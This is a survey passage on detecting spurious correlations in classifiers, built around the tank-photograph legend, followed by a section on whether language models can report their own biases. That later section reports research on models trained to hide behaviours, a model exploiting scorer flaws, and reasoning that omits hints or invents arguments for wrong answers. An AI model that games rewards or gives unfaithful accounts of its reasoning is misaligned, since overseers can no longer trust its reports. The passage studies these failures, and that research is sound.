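When some labels are wrong, the setting that balanced the groups perfectly with clean labels favours the rule "dark means tank", which is wrong on almost every photograph. This happens whenever $\lambda$ is above 9, assuming the classifier doesn't memorise individual photographs. Setting $\lambda$ to 6 works well, but choosing that value requires either a rough estimate of how many labels are wrong or a way to check the result.

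### Group labels hidden in the settings

Liu and colleagues tried many settings and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a separate collection in which every example had a group label. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. LfF's fell from 78.0% to 44.1% on Waterbirds and from 77.2% to 24.4% on CelebA. All four of the lower figures are worse than those for ordinary training, although the settings for ordinary training had been tuned with group labels.

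The number of training passes matters because a classifier that trains too briefly makes mistakes of every kind, and one that trains too long makes hardly any. On Waterbirds, JTT worked well when the first classifier trained for 40 to 60 passes and worse outside that range. Average accuracy is a poor guide to the right number because the exceptions barely affect it.

JTT doesn't need many group labels. With 119 labelled validation images from Waterbirds it still reached 86.9%, though with half as many it reached only 76.0%. But needing any group labels is a problem for detecting an unknown bias, because somebody has to know that the background matters before labelling images by it. Liu and colleagues list this among the method's limitations.

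A more recent method doesn't require group labels or stopping training at the right time. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, starts with a fully trained network, whose loss no longer separates exceptions from other examples. Kumar applies the same disturbance to every training image and records which predictions flip. Predictions seldom flip for examples that follow the shared rule, but flip far more often for those the network has fitted individually. Giving these fragile examples more weight raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true group labels. A mislabelled photograph that the network has memorised should also be fragile, so this test probably still can't distinguish wrong labels from exceptions.

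*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* reports that widely used scores of example difficulty depend largely on the spurious feature and poorly measure how difficult the core feature is. If brightness is the spurious feature, a dark photograph with a tank in plain view could score as harder than a bright one in which branches hide most of the tank.

### Classifiers that fit the labels and disagree elsewhere

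When the training data contain no exceptions, unlabelled photographs from somewhere else may still contain some. Lee and colleagues use them to train several classifiers at once. Their method, DivDis, is a single network with several heads, which are separate final layers that each give their own answer. The loss is

$$L=\sum_i\text{Fit}(f_i)+a\sum_{i\neq j}I(f_i;f_j)+b\sum_i\text{Balance}(f_i),$$

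where $f_i$ is the $i$-th head, and $a$ and $b$ are settings.

The first term is low when every head fits the training labels. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled photographs, which is zero when the predictions are independent. The third is high when a head gives nearly all the unlabelled photographs the same label.

The second term trains the heads to be independent, not just to disagree, because a head could give the opposite of the brightness answer on every unlabelled photograph and still use only brightness. If the unlabelled photographs contain all four groups equally, a brightness head and its opposite share one bit of information, the maximum for two possible answers, while a brightness head and a tank head share none. But if brightness and tanks still go together in 80% of the unlabelled photographs, the brightness and tank heads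 share about 0.28 bits, and a less useful pair of heads could have a lower loss.

To choose between the heads, DivDis ranks the unlabelled photographs by how much the heads disagree, and a person labels the top few. In the tank example, these would be dark tanks and bright forests. Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds from which they had removed every exception, using the original validation images as unlabelled data. Its worst-group accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for a pair of classifiers trained independently. With four labels, DivDis did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128.

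DivDis depends less than JTT on group labels for tuning. On ordinary Waterbirds, it scored 85.6% when tuned for worst-group accuracy and 81.0% when tuned for average accuracy. On CelebA, it scored 55.0% either way, which is better than JTT tuned without group labels but far below JTT tuned with them.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train the classifiers one after the other. In their method, D-BAT, the first classifier trains in the ordinary way. The second must also fit the labels, but its loss includes a penalty for agreeing with the first on each unlabelled photograph:

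$$\mathcal{A}=-\log\big(p_1^{(0)}p_2^{(1)}+p_1^{(1)}p_2^{(0)}\big).$$

Here $p_i^{(c)}$ is the probability that classifier $i$ assigns to class $c$. Suppose the first classifier assigns 99% probability to "tank" for a bright forest. The penalty is 3.92 if the second classifier also assigns 99% to "tank", and 0.02 if it assigns 99% to "forest".

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in an idealised case much like the extreme tank data. Two features each predict the label perfectly in training, the first classifier uses only one of them, and the unlabelled data are spread evenly over the combinations missing from training. A second classifier that minimises the loss then uses only the other feature. In an experiment where colour fully determined the digit during training, accuracy on randomly coloured digits rose from 12.3% to 90.2%.

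The choice of unlabelled data matters a great deal. In a test that paired digits with cars and trucks, D-BAT reached 73.3% when the unlabelled pictures came from the test distribution, but only 58.0% when they showed frogs, cats and other non-vehicles. Guessing gives 50%. *Agree to Disagree* also warns that a bad choice can introduce a new shortcut. For example, if the unlabelled photographs came from a grainier camera, the second classifier could follow brightness on clean pictures and do the opposite on grainy ones, without learning anything about tanks. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, which examined DivDis and D-BAT, also found such methods highly sensitive to the distribution of the data.

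For the main results, Pagliardini and colleagues kept whichever of the two classifiers had the higher validation accuracy. This requires no group labels, but the validation set must include labelled examples that break the correlation. If it contained only bright images of tanks and dark images of forests, both classifiers would score perfectly.

### The tank classifier, built at last

The company Aligned AI has tried this approach on the tank legend. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman collected photographs of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, and used them to fine-tune CLIP ViT, a pretrained image model. The classifier separated the training photographs perfectly. They then ran it on unlabelled photographs in which tanks and brightness were less strongly correlated. In a random sample of 30, the half it rated more tank-like contained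 more pictures without tanks than with them.

Their algorithm used the unlabelled photographs to produce a second classifier that fit the original labels in a different way. According to the post, the two photographs on which the classifiers disagreed most were enough to show that the first relied on brightness and the second on tanks. The second classifier then sorted the unlabelled photographs correctly.

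This seems to be the closest anyone has come to recreating the story with a successful outcome, but it is hard to know how much weight to give it because the post contains no accuracy figures, count of the photographs or description of the algorithm. A reader who asked for technical details was referred to some earlier posts and a forthcoming paper. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, later proposed learning a set of concepts when the spurious correlation is complete. Selective disagreement makes sense because two good classifiers should disagree about a dark tank but not about a bright one.

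Even if the demonstration worked as described, people chose the second classifier because they already knew the labels were supposed to mean tanks, whereas archivists who wanted to sort their photographs by exposure would have kept the first.

### Features inside the network

Another approach examines the features a classifier has learned and asks a person about each one. This is how Neuhaus and colleagues found the bird feeder among the hummingbirds. They start from the network's last internal layer, a list of 2,048 numbers for each image. For a given class, the network multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get the score for that class. The researchers collect these weighted numbers for all the training images of the class and apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which they vary most. They call the method neural PCA. The score of image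 $x$ for class $k$ then splits into one contribution from each direction:

$$f_k(x)=\sum_l\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)+\text{constant}.$$

For each of the 128 directions with the most variation, the software starts from a plain grey image and changes it to make that direction's contribution as large as possible. If the result shows a feeder and no bird, and the network confidently classifies it as a hummingbird, the feeder alone is probably enough to produce that label. This step requires a network made robust to tiny adversarial changes in its input, because with an ordinary network the grey image turns into meaningless noise.

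A person then looks at the ten directions whose images the network classified most confidently, along with five training images for each and heat maps of the relevant areas. A direction counts as spurious if the generated image mainly shows something other than the class object, the training images consistently contain that thing, and the heat maps fall mostly outside the class object. A second labeller rejected 15 of the 337 directions the first had marked as spurious. The method uses no group labels and relies instead on the labeller knowing what the class object is, such as a hummingbird.

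Combining neurons seems to help find spurious features. Singla and Feizi's earlier search looked at single neurons and reported no spurious feature in 46 of the 100 classes that Neuhaus and colleagues chose for their test set. The comparison somewhat favors the newer method, because the test set consists of features that method found.

That test set, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 real photographs for each of 100 spurious features, all without the class object. It measures, for example, how well a classifier's "hummingbird" score separates photographs of real hummingbirds from photographs of feeders without hummingbirds. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The hardened network averaged 0.630. Strong models trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes scored between about 0.80 and 0.88, and models first trained on a larger version with about 21,000 classes scored 0.89 to 0.92.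 A photograph entered the set only if at least two of four chosen classifiers misclassified it, so these scores are lower than they would be on randomly chosen photographs of the same spurious features.

SpuFix also uses the known spurious directions to correct a model without retraining it. It removes a direction's contribution to the score whenever that contribution is positive. This raised the hardened network from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ordinary accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. The best models gained less than 0.01.

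Neural PCA relies on the spurious feature varying within the class. Only some hummingbird photographs contain a feeder, so the feeder forms its own direction. In the tank data, nearly every tank photograph is bright, so much of the effect of brightness would end up in the constant, which nobody inspects.

### A second network that searches for the bias

Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, search with a generator instead of a fixed set of images. The generator turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. Moving the vector steadily in one direction can change a single property of the picture, such as a person's apparent age. Li and Xu look for the direction that most affects the classifier. They generate a series of $N$ pictures $I_1,\dots,I_N$ along a candidate direction and minimise

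$$\mathcal{L}_V=-\log\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\big|P(\hat t\mid I_{i+1})-P(\hat t\mid I_i)\big|,$$

which is low when the classifier's answer changes a lot from one picture to the next.

With this loss alone, the search would often find the core feature, since adding a tank should change the classifier's answer. Li and Xu therefore add a penalty for moving in the direction of the property the classifier is meant to recognise. They find that direction from labelled examples. A person then looks at the pictures the search produces and names the bias. But if the labelled examples came from the 1,000 biased photographs, the tank direction would include brightness, and the penalty would steer the search away from the bias it was meant to find.

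The measured results are weak. In 480 artificial set-ups with a known bias, the researchers compared the direction they found with the true one using absolute cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for perpendicular directions. It averaged 0.23 on one dataset and 0.17 on the other. By comparison, two random directions in ten dimensions average about 0.26, and small generators of this kind often have about ten latent dimensions. The method did avoid the core feature better than its rivals.

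Editing one property at a time produced more persuasive examples on photographs. A cat classifier responded to the shade of the fur, a tower classifier to whether the tower looked like the Eiffel Tower, and a bedroom classifier to the number of beds. A developer might not have thought to check any of these properties. They may not all be spurious, since more beds may be fairly good evidence of a bedroom. The same kind of editing can also produce new training data.

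Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022), in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, dropped the generator and searched real photographs. Their system, DebiAN, has a discoverer and a classifier. The discoverer takes training images of one class and divides them into two groups so that the classifier does much better on one than on the other. If $\bar P_1$ and $\bar P_0$ are the classifier's average probabilities for the right answer in the two groups, $n_1$ and $n_0$ are their sizes and $n$ is the total, the discoverer minimises

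$$-\log\big|\bar P_1-\bar P_0\big|\;-\;\log\Big(1-\frac{|n_1-n_0|}{n}\Big).$$

The second term keeps the discoverer from putting all the examples into one group. The classifier then trains with extra weight on the group where it does worse, and training alternates between the two networks.

In the tank example, suppose the classifier gives "tank" a probability of 0.95 on each of the 475 bright tanks and 0.05 on each of the 25 dark ones. Dividing them exactly by brightness gives a gap of 0.90 between the averages, but the groups are very unequal in size, and the loss is $-\log(0.90\times0.10)=2.41$. Moving 225 bright tanks into the dark group makes the groups equal and reduces the gap to 0.09, but the loss is still 2.41. The loss is the same whenever the smaller group contains all the dark tanks, no matter how many bright ones it also contains. According to the paper, the balancing term can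 make the correct division harder to find, but in its tests the term raised accuracy slightly, from 70.6% to 72.0%.

Those tests used digits with two coloured halves. The left colour matched the digit in 99% of training images and the right colour in 95%. On a balanced test, ordinary training reached 57.4% accuracy. LfF reached only 52.0% because it corrected for the left colour and then relied on the right. DebiAN did best at 72.0%, but it scored only 16.0% on images where neither colour matched the digit, compared with 10% for guessing among ten digits.

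DebiAN used accuracy on validation images without group labels to decide when to stop training. On CelebA's blond-hair task, its worst-group accuracy was 52.9%, compared with 37.9% for ordinary training and 43.3% for LfF under the same conditions. LfF had scored 77.2% on this task when Liu and colleagues tuned it with group labels. The set-ups differ, but the gap between LfF's two scores suggests that much of the higher one came from the labels.

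The discoverer can fail in the same ways as the error-based methods. If all the tank photographs are bright, the classifier does well on all of them and there is no gap to find. A mislabelled photograph also gets a low probability for its recorded label, so it is likely to be put in the weaker group. Taking turns may not always help. When Liu and colleagues updated JTT's error set every 10 passes through the data, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when they updated it every 50.

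### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers distinguish methods by whether they use group labels to choose settings. *NeuronTune* (2025) calls methods semi-supervised if they need a few held-out group labels for their best results, and unsupervised only if they use none. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025) makes a similar distinction and calls the case without such labels more realistic and more challenging.

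Other papers still classify methods as free of group labels even when those labels were used to choose the settings. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) lists JTT among methods that do not rely on group annotations, and takes its competitors' results from the original papers where it can. JTT's original paper used group labels to choose the settings for its headline results, so a table compiled this way can make a method that uses no group labels at all look worse than it is. Group labels also remain common in the repair step. All but one of the correction methods in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) require them.

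Newer detectors still make assumptions, though some differ from the earlier ones. *Sebra* (2025) ranks training examples by how strongly they show a common spurious cue, without human help, and reports average improvements of 10% on CelebA and on UrbanCars, another test with planted correlations. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) groups the examples of each class in several networks' internal representations and combines the results, because a bias that is hard to see in one network may be clearer in another. This method improved worst-group accuracy on seven benchmarks covering images, language, speech and medical scans. Agreement between networks is good evidence that a grouping is real, but not that it reflects a bias, since dog breeds would also form such groups.

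A group of examples is also of little use if a person can't tell what they have in common. *UNMASK* (2026), which works on text classifiers, produces readable rules instead of numbered clusters, then tests whether the classifier relies on those rules. A person still has to judge the results, but has specific rules to assess.

The most explicit substitute for that judgement comes from pretraining. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) deals with cases such as fine-tuning texts that teach a task but all happen to be in the voice of one persona. One of its assumptions is that "spurious means surprising". The persona and the task were unrelated in the broad pretraining data, so their correlation in the fine-tuning texts is unexpected and should change the model's weights more than the task does. This seems reasonable for an odd persona, but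 it would probably work less well for hummingbirds and feeders, which already appear together many times in pretraining data.

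## Whether language models can report their own biases

A developer who uses a language model as a classifier, for instance to approve loans or pick the better of two essays, can ask it what drives its decisions, which isn't possible with an image classifier. Asking requires no group labels or extra data. In 2021, Schick and colleagues tried an early version they called self-diagnosis, in which a language model judged whether a text had an undesirable property such as toxicity. This method assesses the text but doesn't explain why a model made a particular decision.

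### Three ways to arrive at the right answer

Suppose a model that approves loans has learned to favour applicants who write formally, and it reports this bias when a developer asks what biases it has. The answer is correct, but it could come from any of three sources.

- General knowledge. The model's training text probably included articles about biased lending, so it might name formal writing even if it had no such bias.
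- Inference from its own outputs. If its earlier decisions appear in the conversation, it can look for a pattern in them, as anyone else could.
- Access to its own internal state. The answer then depends on whatever inside the model produces the preference. Philosophers call this privileged access, because outsiders don't have it.

A model that infers something about itself from its own output can easily seem to have privileged access to that information. Comsa and Shanahan (2025) reported that a model could identify its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, after writing a sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a follow-up in which researchers asked for a "crazy" sentence. The model then generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was, so it was apparently judging by the sentence's style.

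An experiment can separate the three sources. A researcher makes many copies of the loan model and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to train it to favour formal or informal writing. The training examples show the preference but never state it. The researcher then asks each copy about its preference in a new conversation, where it can't see its decisions. General knowledge gives every copy the same answer, which is right for about half of them. Inference from outputs also does no better than chance until the researcher shows the copy its decisions. If the copies still answer correctly more often than chance, the information must come from something that training changed inside them.

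The researcher also needs to test whether a different model could predict the first model's responses just as well. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) suggests training one to do so. If it is as accurate as the first model, there is no evidence that the first model has privileged access.

### Asking models about preferences they have learned

An early test, *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024), fine-tuned GPT-3 to classify short strings of words by simple rules, such as whether a string contains "lizard". For ten rules it was more than 90% accurate, even on strings altered to catch a model using a slightly different rule. But when the researchers asked it to state the rule, it failed in all 200 attempts. After further training on correct explanations, it still never stated seven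 of the ten rules correctly. GPT-4 correctly stated the rules it applied best 72% of the time, but its prompt included labelled examples, so it may have inferred the rules from those, as a person could.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, fine-tuned models on choices that were consistently risky or consistently cautious, then asked the models to describe themselves without including those choices in the conversation. The models reported their new tendencies with significant accuracy. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, point out that the models may have access to the tendency, or that training them to take risks may also have trained them to call themselves risk-seeking.

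Plunkett and colleagues then ran something close to the coin-toss experiment. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. "Macbeth", for example, always chose between two condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute $i$ had a random weight $\omega_i$ between −100 and 100, and the character chose the option $o$ with the higher total

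$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i\,o_i,$$

where $o_i$ is the option's value on that attribute. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character and never showed them the weights. New choices showed that the models had learned the weights well. In separate conversations, the researchers asked how heavily the models weighed each attribute.

| Correlation with the weights the model actually used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
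|---|---|---|
| Reports before fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after fine-tuning on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The near-zero correlations before fine-tuning rule out general knowledge as the main source, and the separate conversations rule out inference from visible choices. But a correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the real weights. A developer could use such reports to identify possible biases, but would have to check each one.

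In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so more accurately than other models trained on the same data. But a model could do this by computing its answer internally and reporting some property of it. It could then predict that it would reject an application without identifying informal writing as the reason, and a developer could get the same prediction by running the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence that models have privileged access to their own internal states as mixed. It reports that models' stated judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

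*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested whether a simple classifier could match a model's predictions about its own beliefs. It revisited an earlier experiment in which a prompt contradicted a fact the model had learned, for example by giving Rome as the capital of France. The experimenters measured from the model's internal activations how strongly it held each belief, sorted the results into three levels, and had the model predict the level. Llama 3-70B was right 46% of the time about its belief in the true answer. A classifier trained only on the model's initial representations of the two words, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time. For Gemma 3-27B, the figures were 48% and 57%. The models could therefore have done the task without using any information about how strongly they held each belief.

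Singh and colleagues also revisited an experiment from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), in which researchers add a concept's pattern to a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects anything. They added trials in which the prompt only told the model that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B often classified these as internal tampering too, and its accuracy was near chance when it had to distinguish the two kinds of trial. The model may have detected only that something was unusual, which would be little help with a learned bias because such a bias is part of how the model normally works.

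### Training a model to describe itself

The most practical recent work trains models to report their own behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a language model, each with a known behaviour, such as always choosing the cheapest home. They then trained one small set of additional weights, called an adapter, that makes any of these copies describe its behaviour. They hope the adapter will also work on a copy whose behaviour nobody knows.

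An adapter can help language models report their own trained behaviours to some extent. Without one, the Qwen3 models tested correctly described their behaviours less than 10% of the time, whatever their size. With one, the rate for new behaviours of familiar kinds was 37.7% in the smallest model and 77.3% in the largest. AuditBench, a harder test, consists of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were further trained not to disclose them. Given ten guesses per model, an AI agent found the hidden behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool.

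When a behaviour was already present in the model on which Shenoy and colleagues trained the adapter, the rate of correct reports fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. A bias from the original training may therefore be harder to report than one that fine-tuning added. In another test, a model had learned habits that exploit flaws in an automatic scoring system. It reported 16 of 52 habits with the adapter and two without it, but never stated that it was pursuing high scores. Adapters also often report behaviours from their own training set that the model doesn't have. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that the reports involve privileged access.

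Researchers also trained these behaviours deliberately, usually with examples chosen to show them. An accidental spurious feature is probably harder for a model to report, because the same examples teach the intended task. For example, a model that has learned to recognise tanks by their brightness could sincerely describe itself as a tank detector.

### Explanations that leave out the cue

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, so a developer might look for a bias there instead of asking the model about it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested this approach by giving models multiple-choice questions with a hint added, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours answer A. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the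 hint was longer on average, so brevity did not explain the omissions.

A second experiment tested something closer to a learned bias. The researchers rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, until it followed the hints on more than 99% of questions. In most test settings, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning less than 2% of the time, and it often constructed an argument for the wrong answer instead. Anthropic notes that the questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning, and that harder tasks might force a model to reveal more.

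*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used the same six kinds of hint on 12 openly available models and found acknowledgement rates that ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' preliminary reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers.

Researchers later repeated the tests on thirty models, all of which still followed some hints. They could not reproduce the DeepSeek figure, perhaps partly because an older and a newer judging model scored the same transcripts very differently. Every model disclosed correct hints less often than wrong ones. The median gap was 19 percentage points even after the researchers dropped questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without a hint. This makes self-reports less useful for finding spurious features, which usually point to the right answer in familiar data.

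*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That may be true, since no explanation lists every influence, but a developer who reads the reasoning to find unknown biases will still miss any bias it omits.

Language models that judge texts can also be biased by information their explanations leave out. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six models to choose between pairs of responses, one labelled as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, and then swapped the labels. With stories, the swap changed Claude 3 Haiku's rate of choosing the first response by 71 percentage points, yet its explanations never mentioned the dates. With factual answers, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned the dates in 46% and 57% of explanations, but swapping the labels still shifted their choices by 37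 and 32 points, so acknowledging the dates did not remove the bias. Kumar (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, found that model judges' explanations shifted to fit irrelevant labels, although a procedure called Proof-Before-Preference made the explanations markedly more stable.

### Errors that come with high confidence

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) shows that spurious correlations cause many methods for detecting a language model's false statements, known as hallucinations, to fail. These methods look for uncertainty rather than relying on the model's explanations, either by measuring its confidence or by checking whether it repeats the same answer.

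In one study, researchers invented 20,000 people, each with a name and six attributes, such as a birth city and an employer. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability $\rho$, and otherwise the attribute was random. The researchers trained language models on some of the profiles and tested several detectors, including confidence measures and probes of the models' activations. Some detectors worked well at $\rho=0$, but all became much worse as $\rho$ rose.

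A small calculation shows why confidence fails. Suppose $\rho=0.9$ and there are 100 possible birth cities. For someone the model has never encountered, the city that goes with the surname is right with probability

$$0.9+0.1\times\tfrac{1}{100}=0.901.$$

A model that gives this answer with 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated. But it is equally confident about the roughly one person in ten for whom the answer is wrong, and it will repeat the answer every time it is asked. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified class of models. If 99% of the examples in a region are labelled +1 and 1% are labelled −1, a model that generalises well outputs about $0.99-0.01=0.98$ throughout that region. A fixed confidence threshold below 0.98 therefore can't separate facts the model has learned from guesses based on the correlation.

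Enlarging the models from 100 million to a billion parameters did not solve the problem. Training them to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well as the correlation grew stronger.

The researchers found a similar pattern in existing models, including GPT-5, using factual questions. To estimate how strongly each question was associated with the model's answer, they measured how often the people, places and things in both appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. The more often these appeared together, the more confident and consistent the models' answers were. In the two open models on which the researchers could run the full set of detectors, most detectors were barely better than chance on the questions with the strongest associations. This measure is only a rough stand-in for spurious correlation, since things often appear together for good reasons, but the agreement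 with the controlled experiment is persuasive.

### A language model that examines another classifier

If self-reports and confidence are unreliable, a second language model can help test the classifier. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built a system that does this for models that decide on loans, job interviews and university admissions. A language model reads 30 applications without seeing the decisions and proposes attributes that might affect the decisions. The system then makes two versions of each application that differ in one attribute. It flags the attribute if the decisions shift consistently in one direction and the deciding model's reasoning cites the attribute in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

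In one test, a system built by Arcuschin and colleagues added a sentence about religion to 2,500 loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from majority religions, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the changed decisions. The system also found 34 of 40 hidden biases that the researchers had planted in another model. However, it can't find a bias that nobody proposes, and users must decide which of the flagged attributes are legitimate.

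*UNMASK* applies the same idea to classifiers that produce only a label. Its main test uses MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A language model reads batches of training pairs without their labels and proposes surface cues, such as a negative word in the second sentence. It writes each cue as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. The system repairs faulty code, merges duplicates, and keeps the cues that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.

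An association in the data doesn't show that the classifier uses the cue, so the next step is a screening test. For a cue $b$ associated with label $y_k$, the system takes the examples that contain the cue but have a different correct label, and measures how often the classifier still predicts $y_k$:

$$r_{\text{present}}=P(\hat y=y_k\mid b=1,\;y\ne y_k).$$

It compares this with the rate $r_{\text{absent}}$ for a control group without the cue. In the tank data, the cue would be brightness and the label "tank". Suppose the classifier answers "tank" for 10 of the 25 bright forests and 19 of the 475 dark ones, which is 40% against 4%. The two-proportion test divides the difference by the variation expected from chance if the true rates were equal. With the pooled rate $29/500=0.058$,

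$$z=\frac{0.40-0.04}{\sqrt{0.058\times0.942\times\left(\frac{1}{25}+\frac{1}{475}\right)}}\approx 7.5.$$

A value above about 1.64 would be significant at the usual 5% level, so brightness would easily pass. The extreme version of the data has no bright forests, which makes $r_{\text{present}}$ impossible to calculate. The test uses the training examples, so it could also miss a bias if the classifier had memorised the exceptions.

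The classifier might still be responding to something that merely accompanies the cue. *UNMASK* therefore has GPT-4o make a small edit that removes the cue but keeps the correct label. The cue's own code checks that it has gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the relevant meaning has survived. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. The system then compares the classifier's probability for $y_k$ before and after the edit:

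$$\Delta p=p(y_k\mid x_{\text{edited}})-p(y_k\mid x).$$

The classifier counts as using the cue if the average drop is statistically significant and larger than a small threshold. When people inspected 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label.

*UNMASK* selected ten cues from MNLI. The edits confirmed nine of them for BERT, an older pretrained language model, and six for its successor RoBERTa. One cue that made a label's odds ten times higher affected neither model, which shows why the edits are necessary. In film reviews, *UNMASK* found cues strongly associated with favourable or unfavourable labels, but the edits confirmed none of the 13 it could test. Most of these were words that express the reviewer's opinion. Edits that removed such words had to express the same opinion another way, and the classifier could still detect it.

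The confirmed cues can also replace hand-made group labels. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, retraining BERT's last layer on groups built from the cues raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. A simpler search for words associated with toxicity found only insults, while *UNMASK* found references to six of the eight demographic groups that human annotators marked. With one alternative to last-layer retraining, however, the simpler search did better, 69.3% against 66.0%.

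### What an outside examiner can and cannot see

An outside examiner can look for biases without privileged access by comparing the classifier's answers to two versions of a text. The examiner's own training also gives it concepts that the classifier may lack. For example, training only on the 1,000 tank photographs does not require a network to distinguish tanks from brightness, whereas a language model with broad training has encountered tanks at night and empty forests in sunshine.

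This knowledge also lets *UNMASK* get around the two-worlds argument. The examiner can follow the instruction to preserve the correct label only with knowledge of what the label is supposed to mean. For the archive that sorts photographs by exposure, the same procedure would have to preserve brightness and remove the tank.

*UNMASK*'s results may overstate how well the language model that proposed the cues can discover biases. Researchers had documented the main biases in MNLI years earlier, so the model may have recalled some of them from its training text. Biases planted at random would be a fairer test, because the model could not have read about them. Plunkett and colleagues used random weights for the same reason.

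*UNMASK* also can't express some biases, because its cues must fit in a line of code. It could find the word "Reuters" in the news articles that Verma audited, but probably not the newswire's house style. And because edits often remove several cues at once, the measured effect can overstate each cue's importance.

The hardest biases to find may be those that the examiner and classifier share. RoBERTa, with its stronger pretraining, resisted several of the MNLI cues that misled BERT, but its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was lower, at 55.7% against 59.0%. Better pretraining evidently doesn't remove the association between mentions of demographic groups and toxicity. An examiner that has learned the same association might not propose it as spurious, or might reject a sound edit because it no longer classifies the comment as toxic. Using GPT-4o for the edits and Qwen3-32B for the checks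 reduces this risk, but both models learn from large amounts of human writing and will share some of its associations.

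## The proposal to train on generated counterfactuals

*UNMASK* edits a text to test whether a classifier depends on some cue. A developer could also label the edited text and train the classifier on it. This proposal came more from informal online posts than from papers, and most of the posts describe ideas that their writers had not tried.

### Ambiguous inductions

AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* (2015) uses the tank story to describe the underlying problem. An induction is ambiguous when more than one simple concept fits the training examples. If someone gives a red strawberry, a red apple and a red cherry as positive examples and a yellow carrot as a negative one, the intended concept could be red fruit or red objects. With the tanks, it could be camouflaged tanks, sunny days or bright pixels. Bright pixels are by far the simplest of these,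 so a system that always chooses the simplest concept will choose the wrong one.

Yudkowsky would rather have the system notice the alternative concepts and ask which one the user meant. A person in the system's position could ask in words, or produce new pictures that fit some of the concepts but not others, such as a tank on a cloudy day.

Many existing methods let a learner ask a person for labels, but that alone doesn't solve the problem. Yudkowsky imagines a system that has learned to detect brightness instead of tanks and tries to locate the exact boundary between bright and dark. It shows the user random fields of pixels at medium brightness. The user doesn't know what the system is testing, sees no tank in any of them and answers "not a tank" every time. The system then learns to classify only very bright pictures as tanks. The user's answers were all correct, but they reinforced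 the system's mistake because its questions refined the brightness concept without distinguishing brightness from the presence of a tank.

Another possible approach on Yudkowsky's page is to generate random instances of the concept the system has learned and train a second model to distinguish them from the real positive examples. If the concept is "bright", the generated pictures will mostly be bright scenes without tanks, and the second model can separate them from the real photographs by looking for a tank. That would reveal a feature the first concept left out, but it would also reveal everything else the real photographs share, such as the same field or the same camera, so a person would still have to sort through the results. The page also suggests blocking the concept already learned to see whether the system can learn a different one. Pagliardini and colleagues later did something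 close to this with their penalty for agreement.

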